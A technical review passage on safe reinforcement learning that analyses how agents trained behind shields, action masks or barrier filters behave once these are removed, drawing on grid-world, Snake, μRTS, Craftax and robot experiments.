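It is less clear whether the gradual condition added its own penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier draft of the same work by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, describes an immediate negative reward for every action the shield would have forbidden, which shrinks over time. Later, it describes the falling probability p instead. The published version keeps only the probability, and adds that this "will allow negative rewards" when the agent takes a disallowed action. The agent was learning from an intervention penalty if it lost points for every disallowed action, and from ordinary experience if it lost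 points only when it crashed.

In the plotted runs, the policy received the list of possible states as an input throughout, so the program that maintains the list, which needs a model, had to keep running after the shield was removed. An agent trained on the list cannot run without it, and the researchers left that problem to others.

The list does not replace the shield either. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received the observation, the list and whether the shield allowed each action still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

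### The violation counts

The researchers reported violations for REINFORCE only, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield dropped suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

The caption labels these figures as violations "per episode", which cannot be right because the caption also limits each episode to one violation. They are most likely totals over 5,000 episodes. If so, the unshielded agent committed a violation in 63% of its training episodes. The agent that lost its shield suddenly was protected for its first 1,000 episodes, so its 1,867 violations occurred in about 47% of the remaining 4,000.

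The second column is harder to convert into rates because the paper does not state the number of test episodes. Routine evaluations during training ran 10 episodes after every 100 training episodes, or about 500 per task. That is too few to produce 1,023 violations, so the counts must come from a larger test. If that test also had 5,000 episodes per task, the violation rates were about 20% without a shield, 10% after sudden removal and 0.1% after gradual removal. If every row had the same number of episodes, the ratios between rows hold for any test size. Sudden removal left about half as many violations as training without a shield, and gradual removal left about 1/200 as many.

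This is a better result for shielded training than the one in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent trained without a shield to play Snake outperformed the shield-trained agents when all of them played unshielded. But an agent that commits violations in perhaps a tenth of its episodes is not safe. Carr and the other researchers write in the abstract that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting", and that this allows the shield to be disabled. The 502 violations after sudden removal contradict this. Even the 5 after gradual removal break the paper's own rule that the probability of disaster must be zero. The researchers are more careful in the main text, where they acknowledge that gradual removal "cannot prevent safety violations completely".

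The table also gives no breakdown by task and no measure of variation between training runs. If each of the six tasks had 5,000 test episodes, an average of 502 violations per task means 3,012 in all. These could be spread evenly, at about 10% per task, or they could all come from one task with a rate of about 60%.

The first column shows the violations committed during learning after removal. The sudden-removal agent made much of its improvement while committing violations in nearly half of its episodes. In a simulator, these violations use only computing time, but a robot would have crashed more than 1,800 times. Gradual removal reduced the number of violations to 27, partly because the shield was still on some of the time.

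The researchers attribute the shield-trained agents' higher rewards after removal to their earlier experience of reaching the goal. This could also explain some of the fall in violations, since an agent that knows a good route wanders into fewer traps. It doesn't explain the hundredfold difference between sudden and gradual removal. That difference may arise because REINFORCE learns from whole episodes. When a crash ends an episode, the update also discourages the sensible actions that came before it, and sudden removal produces many crashes at once. During gradual removal, the shield still blocks most mistakes, so most episodes end well and the agent keeps the useful behavior it learned. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it compared only one gradual schedule with one sudden removal.

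### The other algorithms

The paper gives limited evidence on shield removal for the other algorithms, although it states that its main observations generally hold for them. The appendix shows switch-off results for DQN and REINFORCE as plots of reward for each task. For DDQN, PPO and SAC, it compares learning with and without a shield but does not show results for switching it off. The paper gives no violation counts for any of the four other algorithms.

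Reward is an unreliable guide to violations in these tasks. The researchers rescaled each task's reward so that the best possible score was about 1. In Refuel and Evade, an agent that crashes scores 0, and so does one that runs out of time without harming anything. Reward separates these outcomes better in Avoid, where an agent that hides in its starting corner for 100 steps loses 100 points and gets a rescaled score of 0.45, while one that a robot catches scores close to 0. REINFORCE without a shield learned to hide in the corner in Avoid, which kept it safe but did not complete the task.

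DQN may also respond to the shield's removal differently from REINFORCE. Like the Q-learning table, its network gets no data about masked actions, so after removal the agent may choose one whose value it overestimates and would then have to correct the estimate through experience.

### Where the shield was protecting the agent

The researchers did not record the states in which violations occurred after the shield was removed, or how soon they occurred. But they examined several situations in which unshielded agents take actions that the shield would block, and these suggest that the agents had not simply failed to learn about the danger.

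In one Obstacle episode, an unshielded DQN agent could have been in the first or second column of the grid. Going south was attractive from the first column but dangerous from the second. The agent's estimated values were 733 for west, 784 for south, 606 for north and 687 for east. It went south twice and hit a trap. The network had learned that south was dangerous in the second column, since it valued south at −456 and west at 499 when all the possible cells were there. When the agent could have been in either column, the network averaged the danger together with the gain.

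This sort of gamble can be the correct choice for an agent that maximizes reward. In Obstacle, leaving the maze is worth 1,000 points and a trap costs 1,000, so a crash costs about 2,000 points in comparison with success. A risk q that saves k steps is worth taking if

2,000 · q < k

Under these rewards, an agent that can save 20 steps should accept any risk below 1%. More training would not remove the resulting violations, since they are part of the best policy. A larger penalty for traps would make violations rarer, but the reach-avoid rule permits no risk. Pranger and Könighofer observed a similar pattern in a grid with lava, where an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

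Time limits can have the same effect. In Refuel, the shield makes the rover turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise drift too far from a station, so the rover may need several attempts to cross. In episodes limited to 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal. The unshielded rover risked running out of power and reached the goal in many but not all episodes. Its advantage disappeared with longer episodes.

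Evade is the clearest example of a shield blocking low-risk actions. The shield often does not restrict the agent at all, and the actions it does block have a very low probability of causing a collision. At one point it blocked a move south, and the agent went east, which was just as good. Later it blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which narrowed down where the robot might be. The unshielded agent took the moves the shield would have blocked and usually avoided a collision, so the two agents earned similar rewards.

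In such a task, continued learning gives the agent little evidence that a blocked move is unsafe. Suppose the move has a 1 in 500 chance of collision and the agent makes it once per episode. Over 4,000 unshielded episodes it would collide about eight times, and the shield would have had to intervene in every episode to prevent those collisions. Each collision loses the agent at most the 10 points for reaching the door, so the move lowers its expected return by no more than 0.02. A learner would have trouble detecting that difference among the ordinary variations in reward, and would have little reason to give up the move if it saved any time.

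## A probabilistic shield removed from a Snake-playing agent

The grid-world agents kept learning after they lost their shield, so their final violation counts reflect both the shielded training and the practice that followed it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a group led by Bettina Könighofer at Graz University of Technology measured the effect of shielded training alone. They stopped training at regular intervals, froze the policy, and had it play 1,000 games of Snake without the shield. They wanted to know whether an agent can learn a safe policy without the crashes that normally teach it what to avoid. In these tests, agents trained with a shield crashed more often than agents trained without one.

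### The game and the risk at each crossing

In two-player Snake, each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the rival so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent controlled one snake, and a fully trained agent controlled the other.

The learner makes a decision only at crossings, where it picks the next corridor. While its snake moves towards a crossing, the shield program calculates the risk of each corridor there. As in other probabilistic shields, the risk assumes that the snake will act as safely as possible afterwards, here over the next 15 steps. The calculation covers every route the rival might take in that time, weighted by a model of the rival's behaviour. The safety rule forbids the learner's head from hitting its own body, the rival's body or the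 rival's head. The rule does not cover the rival hitting the learner's body, so the shield does not prevent the learner from cutting the rival off.

The shield permits a corridor if its risk is at most a fixed threshold λ. If no corridor qualifies, it permits only the safest one. Suppose the three corridors at a crossing have risks of 0.003, 0.04 and 0.6. With λ = 0.01 the snake may take only the first, and with λ = 0.5 it may take the first or the second.

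Because the threshold applies to each choice separately, the permitted risks can add up over a game. Heck and colleagues describe the closely related shields with relative thresholds as heuristic and say their thresholds are hard to tune. In Snake, however, the researchers report that with λ = 0.01 and the shield on, the learner never lost a game through a collision.

The shield's computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. On a desktop or laptop computer, looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took over ten seconds on average. A snake that reaches a crossing before the calculation ends has to wait, and few real-time systems can tolerate that delay.

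### A penalty for every blocked corridor

The plain shield acts as a mask, so the learner gets no data about blocked corridors. The researchers therefore also tested an "informed shield". With this shield, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −100 at each crossing for every corridor the shield blocks, in addition to the ordinary reward for the corridor the snake takes.

This penalty is broader than an ordinary intervention penalty, which applies only when the agent proposes an unsafe action. The informed shield penalizes blocked corridors even if the agent did not propose them, so at a crossing with two blocked corridors the agent receives two penalties without making a mistake. But it receives them only at crossings it reaches, and the shield keeps it away from the most dangerous crossings.

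### A cautious agent and a reckless one

The group's first experiment used a Q-learning agent whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With the shield on, it won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. An agent with this input cannot learn to avoid its rival because it does not know where the rival is. The shielded agent's success therefore depended on the shield, and the researchers did not report a test with the shield removed.

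The two later agents used deep Q-learning (DQN). Their network received the positions of the snakes and apples and a four-layer image of the game, with one layer each for the map, the learner's snake, the rival and the apples. This gave the agents enough information to learn about collisions. They differed in their rewards and maps.

| Event | Cautious agent | Reckless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eating an apple | +30 | +10 |
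| Winning by eating all its apples | +100 | +100 |
| Winning by cutting off the rival | 0 | +100 |
| Tie | −100 | −50 |
| Loss | −100 | −100 |

The researchers trained each agent in four ways, for 270,000 steps each: without a shield, with a plain shield at λ = 0.01, with an informed shield at λ = 0.01, and with an informed shield at λ = 0.5. They counted steps rather than games because shielded games last longer early in training, so an equal number of games would have given the shielded agents more practice. The shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. For the cautious agent, the informed shield at λ = 0.5 did slightly better than the stricter shields, which sometimes kept the snake away from an apple because of a slight risk and let the rival finish first.

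### Violations without the shield

Every 10,000 steps, the researchers had the current policy play 1,000 games without the shield and counted how many it lost by colliding. This gave 27 points on each learning curve.

For the cautious agent, policies trained without a shield had fewer violations and earned clearly more reward than the shield-trained ones. After training with a plain shield, the agent had little ability to avoid collisions, and the informed shield with λ = 0.5 was no better. Training with the informed shield at λ = 0.01 led to significantly fewer violations than either.

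The advantage of training without a shield was larger for the reckless agent. Even the agents that received −100 for every blocked corridor were worse at avoiding collisions than the one trained without a shield. The researchers presented the violation counts only as curves. For the reckless agent, they also ran each final policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01, and tabulated wins and average rewards.

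| Training of the reckless agent | Wins without shield | Average reward | Wins with shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Plain shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed almost equally well. With the shield off, the agent that had trained behind a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the agent that had trained without one. The penalty at λ = 0.01 recovered 78 of those wins, or about 45%.

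### Wins and violations

The learner can lose a game without breaking the safety rule, because the rival may eat its apples first. A policy could also win more games by taking more risks, which would increase its violations. A tie breaks the safety rule because the snakes' heads have collided, but the researchers' curves count only losses through a collision.

The table still gives some idea of how often each policy crashed. With the shield on, the learner failed to win only when the rival finished its apples first. This happened in 87 games for the policy trained without a shield. With the shield off, the same policy failed to win 130 games, so at least 43 of them ended in a collision if it lost the race for apples no more often than before. That assumption is reasonable, because a crash ends a game before the rival can win it and the shield's detours slow the learner down. At most, all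 130 games ended in a collision.

The same reasoning gives 208 to 302 collisions for the policy trained with the plain shield, 143 to 224 for the informed shield at λ = 0.01, and 184 to 259 for the informed shield at λ = 0.5. All of these estimates are higher than the highest estimate for the policy trained without a shield. The wins therefore agree with the curves, but they aren't enough to calculate exactly how many times more often the shield-trained policies crashed.

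The win counts are a better guide than the average rewards, which are too low to be consistent with them. Under the stated rewards, a policy that won 698 games, lost all the others and never ate an apple would average 39.6 points, but the table gives 39.06. The lowest possible average for 741 wins is 48.2, but the table gives 45.05. The researchers may have used a small additional penalty that they did not list, or taken the win counts and average rewards from different games.

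### Why the penalty helped only partly

The informed shield gives its −100 penalty for a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than for the action that causes the collision. The researchers suggest that this timing is wrong because the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with the danger.

At first sight, a Q-learning agent should have the opposite problem. An agent without a shield has to work backwards from the crash to the choice that caused it. Suppose a corridor leads to a loss with a probability of 2% and otherwise to a win. Ignoring apples and discounting, its value is

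0.98 · 100 − 0.02 · 100 = 96

which is only 4 points below a corridor that always leads to a win. As with the low-risk moves in the Evade grid world, the agent would have trouble noticing such a small difference. The informed shield reports −100 for the same corridor at once, which puts it 200 points below the safe one. Its warning is both earlier and 50 times larger.

The explanation makes more sense as a claim about what a neural network can recognize. A snake about to hit a body is a simple pattern in the image, and it recurs all over the map. A corridor's 1.1% risk of collision over the next 15 steps is much harder to read from an image, because it depends on where the rival may go. The penalty also jumps at a threshold, from nothing for a corridor with a 0.9% risk to the full −100 for one with a 1.1% risk. A network that slightly misjudges the threshold will send the snake into some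 corridors the shield would have blocked.

Comparing the two thresholds partly tests whether the distance between the penalty and the crash is the main problem. If it were, λ = 0.5 should have produced safer policies than λ = 0.01, because it penalizes only corridors that are more likely than not to end in a violation and so ties the penalty more closely to the collision. For both agents, the policies trained with λ = 0.5 were less safe, or at least no safer. The reckless agent won 741 games in its final test with λ = 0.5 and 776 with λ = 0.01, a difference that chance could produce in 1,000 games. The cautious agent's curves show a clearer difference in the same direction.

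In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues report results that seem to support the researchers' explanation. They trained 880 agents on balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft, and tested each with a safety filter on and off. Agents that trained without a filter and lost points for actual violations were consistently among the best when no filter was running. Agents that lost points for interventions came second overall, although with PPO they often did better. However, in the docking tasks, agents lost 0.001 points per step for an intervention and at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. The agents with the larger penalty also experienced the violations themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's timing.

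### How many corridors the penalty reaches

The difference between the thresholds may also come from how many corridors each one penalizes. In the example with risks of 0.3%, 4% and 60%, the strict shield marks the 4% and 60% corridors as bad, while the loose one marks only the 60% corridor. Under the loose shield, the agent can learn about the 4% corridor only by taking it, and 96% of the time nothing happens. Such corridors matter once the shield is removed because the agent can enter several of them in one game.

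This explanation fits the order of the results for both agents, but the number of penalties may not have been the cause, because the threshold also changed which corridors the agent could enter during training and so which crossings it saw. The researchers did not train an agent with a plain shield at λ = 0.5, which would have shown what the penalty contributed at that threshold. An agent could also train with a loose shield that blocked only the worst corridors while a stricter calculation decided which ones to penalize.

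By the estimate above, even the strict threshold left at least 143 collisions in 1,000 games, so penalizing more corridors was not enough. At the crossings the agent visited, the λ = 0.01 penalty already covered every corridor the shield would have blocked.

### Learning to play close to the rival

A shield also changes which strategies are worth learning. To cut off the rival, the agent must come close to it, where a mistake by either player can end the game. An unshielded agent loses 100 points each time it tries this and fails, so it learns when to keep away, while a shielded agent can approach without being penalized for most of its mistakes. The researchers observed that all three shield-trained versions of the reckless agent focused on cutting off the rival rather than avoiding it and eating apples.

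Such a strategy increases violations after the shield is removed, even if the agent's judgment at each crossing is no worse. Suppose the agent chooses a fatal corridor 3% of the time when the rival is near. It crashes in about 6% of games if it meets the rival at two crossings per game, and in about 26% if it seeks the rival out and meets it at ten.

The reckless agent showed a larger disadvantage from shielded training than the cautious one, as this explanation predicts. But the cautious agent also showed a disadvantage, although it had no reward for cutting off the rival and mostly kept away from it. Risky play therefore cannot be the whole cause. The two agents also played on different maps, which might account for the larger gap.

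A shield does not always make an agent bolder. In a later demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of collision. Agents whose shields allowed a 3% or 5% risk flew slightly further from the buildings, and an agent whose shield allowed no risk went all the way around. These routes resulted from the shields' restrictions, and the demonstration did not include flights after the shields were removed.

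### No experience of crashing

The shield also kept the snakes out of most dangerous positions during training, so they had little practice escaping an approaching rival, unlike the unshielded learner.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a related problem in agents that learn from a person's judgments of good and bad states. In the baseline methods, the person could judge only states the agent had visited. Those agents tended to avoid unsafe states in training, so they learned nothing about them and often crashed when deployed. The paper's method learned to recognize unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent avoided crashing. The informed shield falls between the baselines and this method, because it evaluates the first wrong turn at each crossing but not the positions that turn leads to.

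In their later overview, Könighofer and colleagues accept that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task. The Snake results do not show how much this matters. The agent with λ = 0.5 could enter corridors with a risk of up to 50%, so it should have had some experience of danger and perhaps of crashes, yet it did worse without the shield than the agent with λ = 0.01. The researchers did not report how often it crashed in training. In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft experiments, by contrast, agents trained with filters that intervened only at the last moment depended on them less than agents trained with filters that made small corrections near the limit. The researchers attribute this to the more varied data that the first group collected.

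### One game and an unknown number of runs

A policy with a true win rate of 87% will usually score within about 21 wins of 870 in a 1,000-game test, so the tests are long enough to measure each policy well. The 94-win difference between the unshielded learner and the best shield-trained agent is far too large to be due to chance in the test games.

It could more easily be an accident of training. The researchers do not state how many times they repeated each training run, and deep Q-learning can produce very different policies from different random starting points. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents for every combination of settings and found that chance partly determined which agents came to depend on the filter. In two-dimensional docking with PPO and one type of filter, agents trained without an intervention penalty succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it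 off, but not all ten were dependent. With the penalty, the success rate fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was removed. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the same penalty showed no dependence, succeeding in 89% of tests with the filter on and 92% with it off. Three of the four Snake conditions could therefore have ranked differently with other random starts, although the disadvantage of shielded training appeared in both agents and at both thresholds.

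The shield calculates risk from a model of the rival's behaviour, and the learner was trained and tested against the same kind of rival. A rival that behaved differently would make the calculated risks wrong and might change how the policies rank. Pranger and Könighofer now offer software that lets the designer replace the model's probabilities with a rival that always makes the worst possible move for the learner. This protects against an inaccurate model but makes the shield stricter. Intervention penalties have worked better with barrier filters on moving robots, so their weak effect in Snake may not be typical.

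The researchers conclude that guaranteeing safety requires a shield during execution, whether or not the agent trained with one. The agent that trained without a shield was the safest policy on its own, but by the estimate above it still crashed in at least 43 of 1,000 games. Adding a shield for the first time at the test raised its wins from 870 to 913. With the shield on, the choice of training made little difference, since the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that chance alone could explain. For a designer who keeps the shield, shielded training then has the advantage that the agent hardly ever crashes while it learns.

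## Action masks removed in a strategy game

The plain shield in Snake worked as a mask, and many other shields are also given to the learning algorithm as masks. Pranger and Könighofer's software converts a shield into a list of yes-or-no values, one per action, and passes it to *Maskable PPO*, a version of PPO in SB3-Contrib that accepts masks. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents with a mask and then ran them without it, an early controlled test of removal. Their mask blocked moves that were invalid under the rules of a game rather than dangerous ones.

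### The score of a barred action

A policy network gives each action a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

In the earlier masking example, scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69 give probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. To bar the first action, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number just before the scores are converted to probabilities. This cuts the first action's probability to zero and raises the others to 60% and 40%.

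After the agent acts, a policy-gradient algorithm changes each score in proportion to two things: how much better the outcome was than expected, and the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The slope is 1 − π for the chosen action and −π for every other action. If the agent chose the second action, the slopes are:

| | Barred action | Second action (chosen) | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
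| Slope from unmasked probabilities | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Slope from masked probabilities | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The mask removes the barred action's score from the calculation, so the gradient for that score is zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is correct for the masked policy. Following it does not optimize the policy that remains when the mask is removed.

Suppose the second action is better than the third, and training continues until the masked policy picks it 99% of the time. The second action's score has then risen by about 2.1 and the third's has fallen by the same amount, while the barred action's score is still 1.61. Without the mask, the agent would choose the barred action 17% of the time. This is below the original 50% only because the second action's score rose, and that rise slows to almost nothing as the action's masked probability approaches 100%.

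The barred action is also now about 20 times as likely as the third action, which the agent tried and found worse. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) likewise note in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* that training penalizes valid actions that turn out badly more than it penalizes invalid ones.

The example treats each score as a separate number. A real network computes its scores from shared weights, so updates in other states also change a barred action's score. If the action is useful where the mask allows it, its score may also rise where the mask forbids it. A barred action's score after training therefore depends on the initial weights and on the effects of updates in other states.

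### Harvesting with and without the mask

Huang and Ontañón used μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game, on square maps of four sizes. The agent commanded a base and a worker. It earned one point for each resource the worker harvested and another for each one the worker brought back. The opposing units never moved. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, and a map counted as solved at 40 points.

Each order had eight parts, including the square of the unit to command, the type of order and the square to attack. Usually only two squares held a unit the agent could command, so a randomly chosen square held one 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. The mask covered the unit to command and the attack target. Other parts could still be wrong, and the game discarded invalid orders.

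The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting. They trained one group with the mask and evaluated it both with and without the mask. A second group trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid order. A third group used "naive masking", which chose actions from the masked probabilities but computed the updates from the unmasked ones, as in the first row of slopes above.

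| Map | Return, mask kept | Return, mask removed | Invalid unit choices per episode, mask removed | Return, best penalty setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 | 0.5 |

Removing the mask cut the agents' return by 16% on the smallest map and 57% on the two largest. Without it, they chose an invalid unit on at least 41% of steps on the smallest map and about 83% on the 16 × 16 map. Masked training had still taught them something about choosing valid units, since a random choice would have been invalid on 87.5% of steps on the smallest map and more than 99% on the two largest.

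The size of the action space matters because the small probabilities of many barred actions add up. Suppose one valid action scores 5 points above every barred action, which makes it 148 times as likely as any one of them. With 14 barred squares, as on the smallest map, the agent would choose a barred square 9% of the time. With 98, 254 and 574 barred squares, it would do so 40%, 63% and 80% of the time. The measured shares are higher than these on the three smaller maps. They also grow with map size, except that the share was slightly lower on the largest map than on the 16 × 16 one. Each map had its own network, and four runs are too few to say whether that difference is real. The effect of size would be small in Snake, where a crossing has only a few corridors, but could be large for a shield that chooses among hundreds of commands.

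### Invalid orders and violations

On the 16 × 16 map, the agents chose an invalid unit on about five steps out of six. They still earned 43% of the points because an invalid order only wasted a step. If each of these orders had been a collision, every episode would have contained many violations. The count of invalid choices is therefore more useful for judging safety than the return, which understates how harmful removing the mask would be if invalid actions were dangerous.

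The test also does not measure the coverage gap. When the game discards an order, it stays in a situation the agent could have met in training, whereas a dangerous action can take a robot somewhere its filter never let it go. The results therefore reflect the probability the agent still gives to barred actions, not the effect of unfamiliar states.

Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents that lost their mask performed significantly better than agents trained with a penalty. This holds for returns on the three larger maps, where penalized agents sometimes struggled to find even the first reward. But the penalized agents made fewer invalid choices. With a penalty of 0.01 or more, they made almost no invalid unit choices, except on the largest map with the heaviest penalty, where they averaged about 50 per episode. On the 10 × 10 map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.1 chose valid units but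 harvested nothing. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned all 40 points with almost no invalid choices, doing better on both measures than the agents that lost their mask.

### Training the unmasked policy as well

With the mask on, agents trained with naive masking solved the two middle maps and averaged 59.6 points on the smallest, where they learned to cross the map and harvest more resources on the other side. But they needed 49% of the training steps to solve the largest map, compared with 18% for ordinary masking, and their policies changed much more abruptly between updates.

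Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested naive masking with the mask removed, using the same maps and training for a million steps. Once the mask was off, agents trained with naive masking kept a return of roughly 30, while agents trained with ordinary masking barely worked on the smallest map and earned nothing on the others. The result for ordinary masking is much worse than Huang and Ontañón's, so the useful behaviour that survived removal in their experiment may depend on details of the training.

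Hou and colleagues prove that the naive update equals the ordinary masked update plus a term that changes the total probability of the barred actions. They present this term as a way to reduce that probability, but whether it does depends on the outcome. In the example, the barred action's slope is −0.5, so its score falls when the outcome is better than expected and rises when it is worse. If the algorithm's predictions were exactly right, these changes would cancel on average. Naive masking can therefore make barred actions less likely while the agent is doing better than predicted, but it does not do so reliably.

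Their alternative trains the unmasked policy directly. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one and limits how much an update can gain by changing this ratio. For this ratio, Hou and colleagues divide the action's unmasked probability by its old masked probability. For the second action in the example, this is 30% over 60%, or 0.5. After a good outcome, the update raises the ratio towards 1 and beyond, which takes probability away from the barred action. After a bad outcome, a ratio this low is already outside PPO's limits, so the update has no effect. Bad outcomes therefore do not reverse the effect of good ones while the barred action still has a lot of probability, as they do in naive masking.

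The run logs that drhou posted in *Drhou's workspace* give the results of the four runs of each method on the smallest map, with the unit mask off:

| Training method | Return in each run | Invalid unit choices per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 1.8, 3.0, 8.1, 15.6 | 164 to 195 |
| Naive masking | 1.1, 18.4, 33, 33 | 133 to 197 |
| Training the unmasked policy | 39.7, 39.9, 39.9, 40 | 27 to 30 |

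The naive runs varied widely. They also trained without the bonus for randomness that the other runs had, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference. Even the agents with an almost perfect return made at least 27 invalid choices per episode, including orders to units that were still busy, so a designer who looked only at their return would see almost no effect from removing the mask.

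A more direct approach adds the total probability of all barred actions, times a weight, to the training loss. Lassoued and colleagues propose this for agents that schedule jobs on factory machines. As with the informed shield in Snake, the penalty covers barred actions that the agent did not choose, but it acts directly on the probabilities rather than through the reward. They expect it to reduce the need for a mask, but they did not test a trained agent with its mask removed.

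### Valid actions that unmasked training suppresses

Training without a mask from the start might avoid the problem of leftover scores, because the agent learns from experience which actions are invalid. However, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this can teach the agent to avoid an action even where it is valid and necessary.

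In one example, an agent must walk down a corridor to a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score and raises the score of "right". The network uses the same weights for "descend" in every state, so its score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. When the agent arrives, it hardly ever tries "descend", the action it needs.

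The researchers prove that if all n actions start with equal probability, the probability of the suppressed action a in the unvisited state s* is at most

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's score in that state. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. With 43 actions and K = 3, the bound is about 0.1%, down from 2.3% at the start. The bound is exponential in K, not in the number of updates. Each reduction is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rare there.

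A bonus for randomness puts a lower limit on the action's probability, but with common settings that limit is too close to zero to be useful. With a bonus weight of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it is e^(−10,000).

The main experiment used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. An agent can descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability that an agent descended when it was allowed to fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, that probability was between about 50% and 100%. The agents without a mask mostly recovered later. After a billion steps, the best-performing of three network designs averaged a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one.

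The shared weights that suppress valid actions in unmasked training instead raise the probability of invalid actions in masked agents. Zabounidis and colleagues found that masked agents gave "descend" a probability of about 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid, up from 2.3% before training. The agents had learned that descending was valuable but not where it was possible. The network's internal features for valid and invalid states had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85, so it scored "descend" similarly in both. Without the mask, these agents would often try to descend where they could not.

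The researchers also report that masked agents' return fell to −0.9 without the true mask. In that test, the true mask was replaced with the output of a validity classifier that these agents had never trained, so the result does not show what the policy does with no mask at all. Agents that did train a classifier, using a method that gives more weight to errors that would change the policy, earned 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the classifier's mask. The classifier was about 99% accurate. If this figure counts each action separately, the classifier was wrong about one of the 43 actions in nearly every second state. Such errors usually waste a step in Craftax, but the mask also prevents agents from walking into lava, where a wrong label could kill them.

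Suppression may also affect an agent that keeps learning after it loses its mask, because it then receives unmasked updates for the first time. These updates would lower an action's score in states where it is forbidden, as the designer wants, but could also lower it in states where it is valid. The theorem covers only states that the agent has not visited. An agent trained with a mask has already used many of these actions successfully, and continued success would push their scores back up, so suppression should be weaker than in an agent that never had a mask. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test training with a mask and then continuing without it.

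## A barrier filter removed from a navigating agent and a humanoid robot

Unlike a mask, a barrier filter measures how far a proposed command is from the nearest safe one, so the size of the correction can serve as a penalty. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with both the correction and the penalty so that they could switch the filter off afterwards. They wanted to do this for humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and whose noisy sensors make a filter unreliable. They first trained a simple navigating agent with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, which separates the effects of the two.

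### The correction and the penalty

The policy proposes a velocity v for a robot at position q. Let a be the gradient of the barrier function h, which here is the robot's clearance, so a points in the direction in which the clearance grows fastest. The filter checks the barrier condition

a · v ≥ −α · h(q)

where the left side is the rate at which the proposed velocity would change the clearance. If the condition holds, the robot executes v. Otherwise it executes

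v_safe = v + (−α · h(q) − a · v) · a / ‖a‖²

which adds just enough velocity along a to satisfy the condition exactly. A filter with many conditions has to solve a quadratic program at every step, but with a single condition this formula is the solution. A simulator can therefore apply it cheaply to thousands of robots at once.

Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.2 metres is at (0.6, 0.8), and an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres is at the origin. The centres are 1 metre apart, so the clearance is 0.3 metres, and a = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 2 per second, the clearance may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. The policy proposes the velocity (−1, −0.5). This gives a · v = −1.0, so the robot would approach 0.4 metres per second too fast. The filter adds 0.4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32), and the robot executes (−0.76, −0.18). Its speed around the obstacle stays at 0.5 metres per second. After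 0.1 seconds its clearance is 0.241 metres, compared with 0.201 metres at the proposed velocity.

The intervention penalty has a shortfall term and a distance term. In the navigation study, it is

r = 100 · [ min(a · v + α · h(q), 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / 0.5²) − 1 ]

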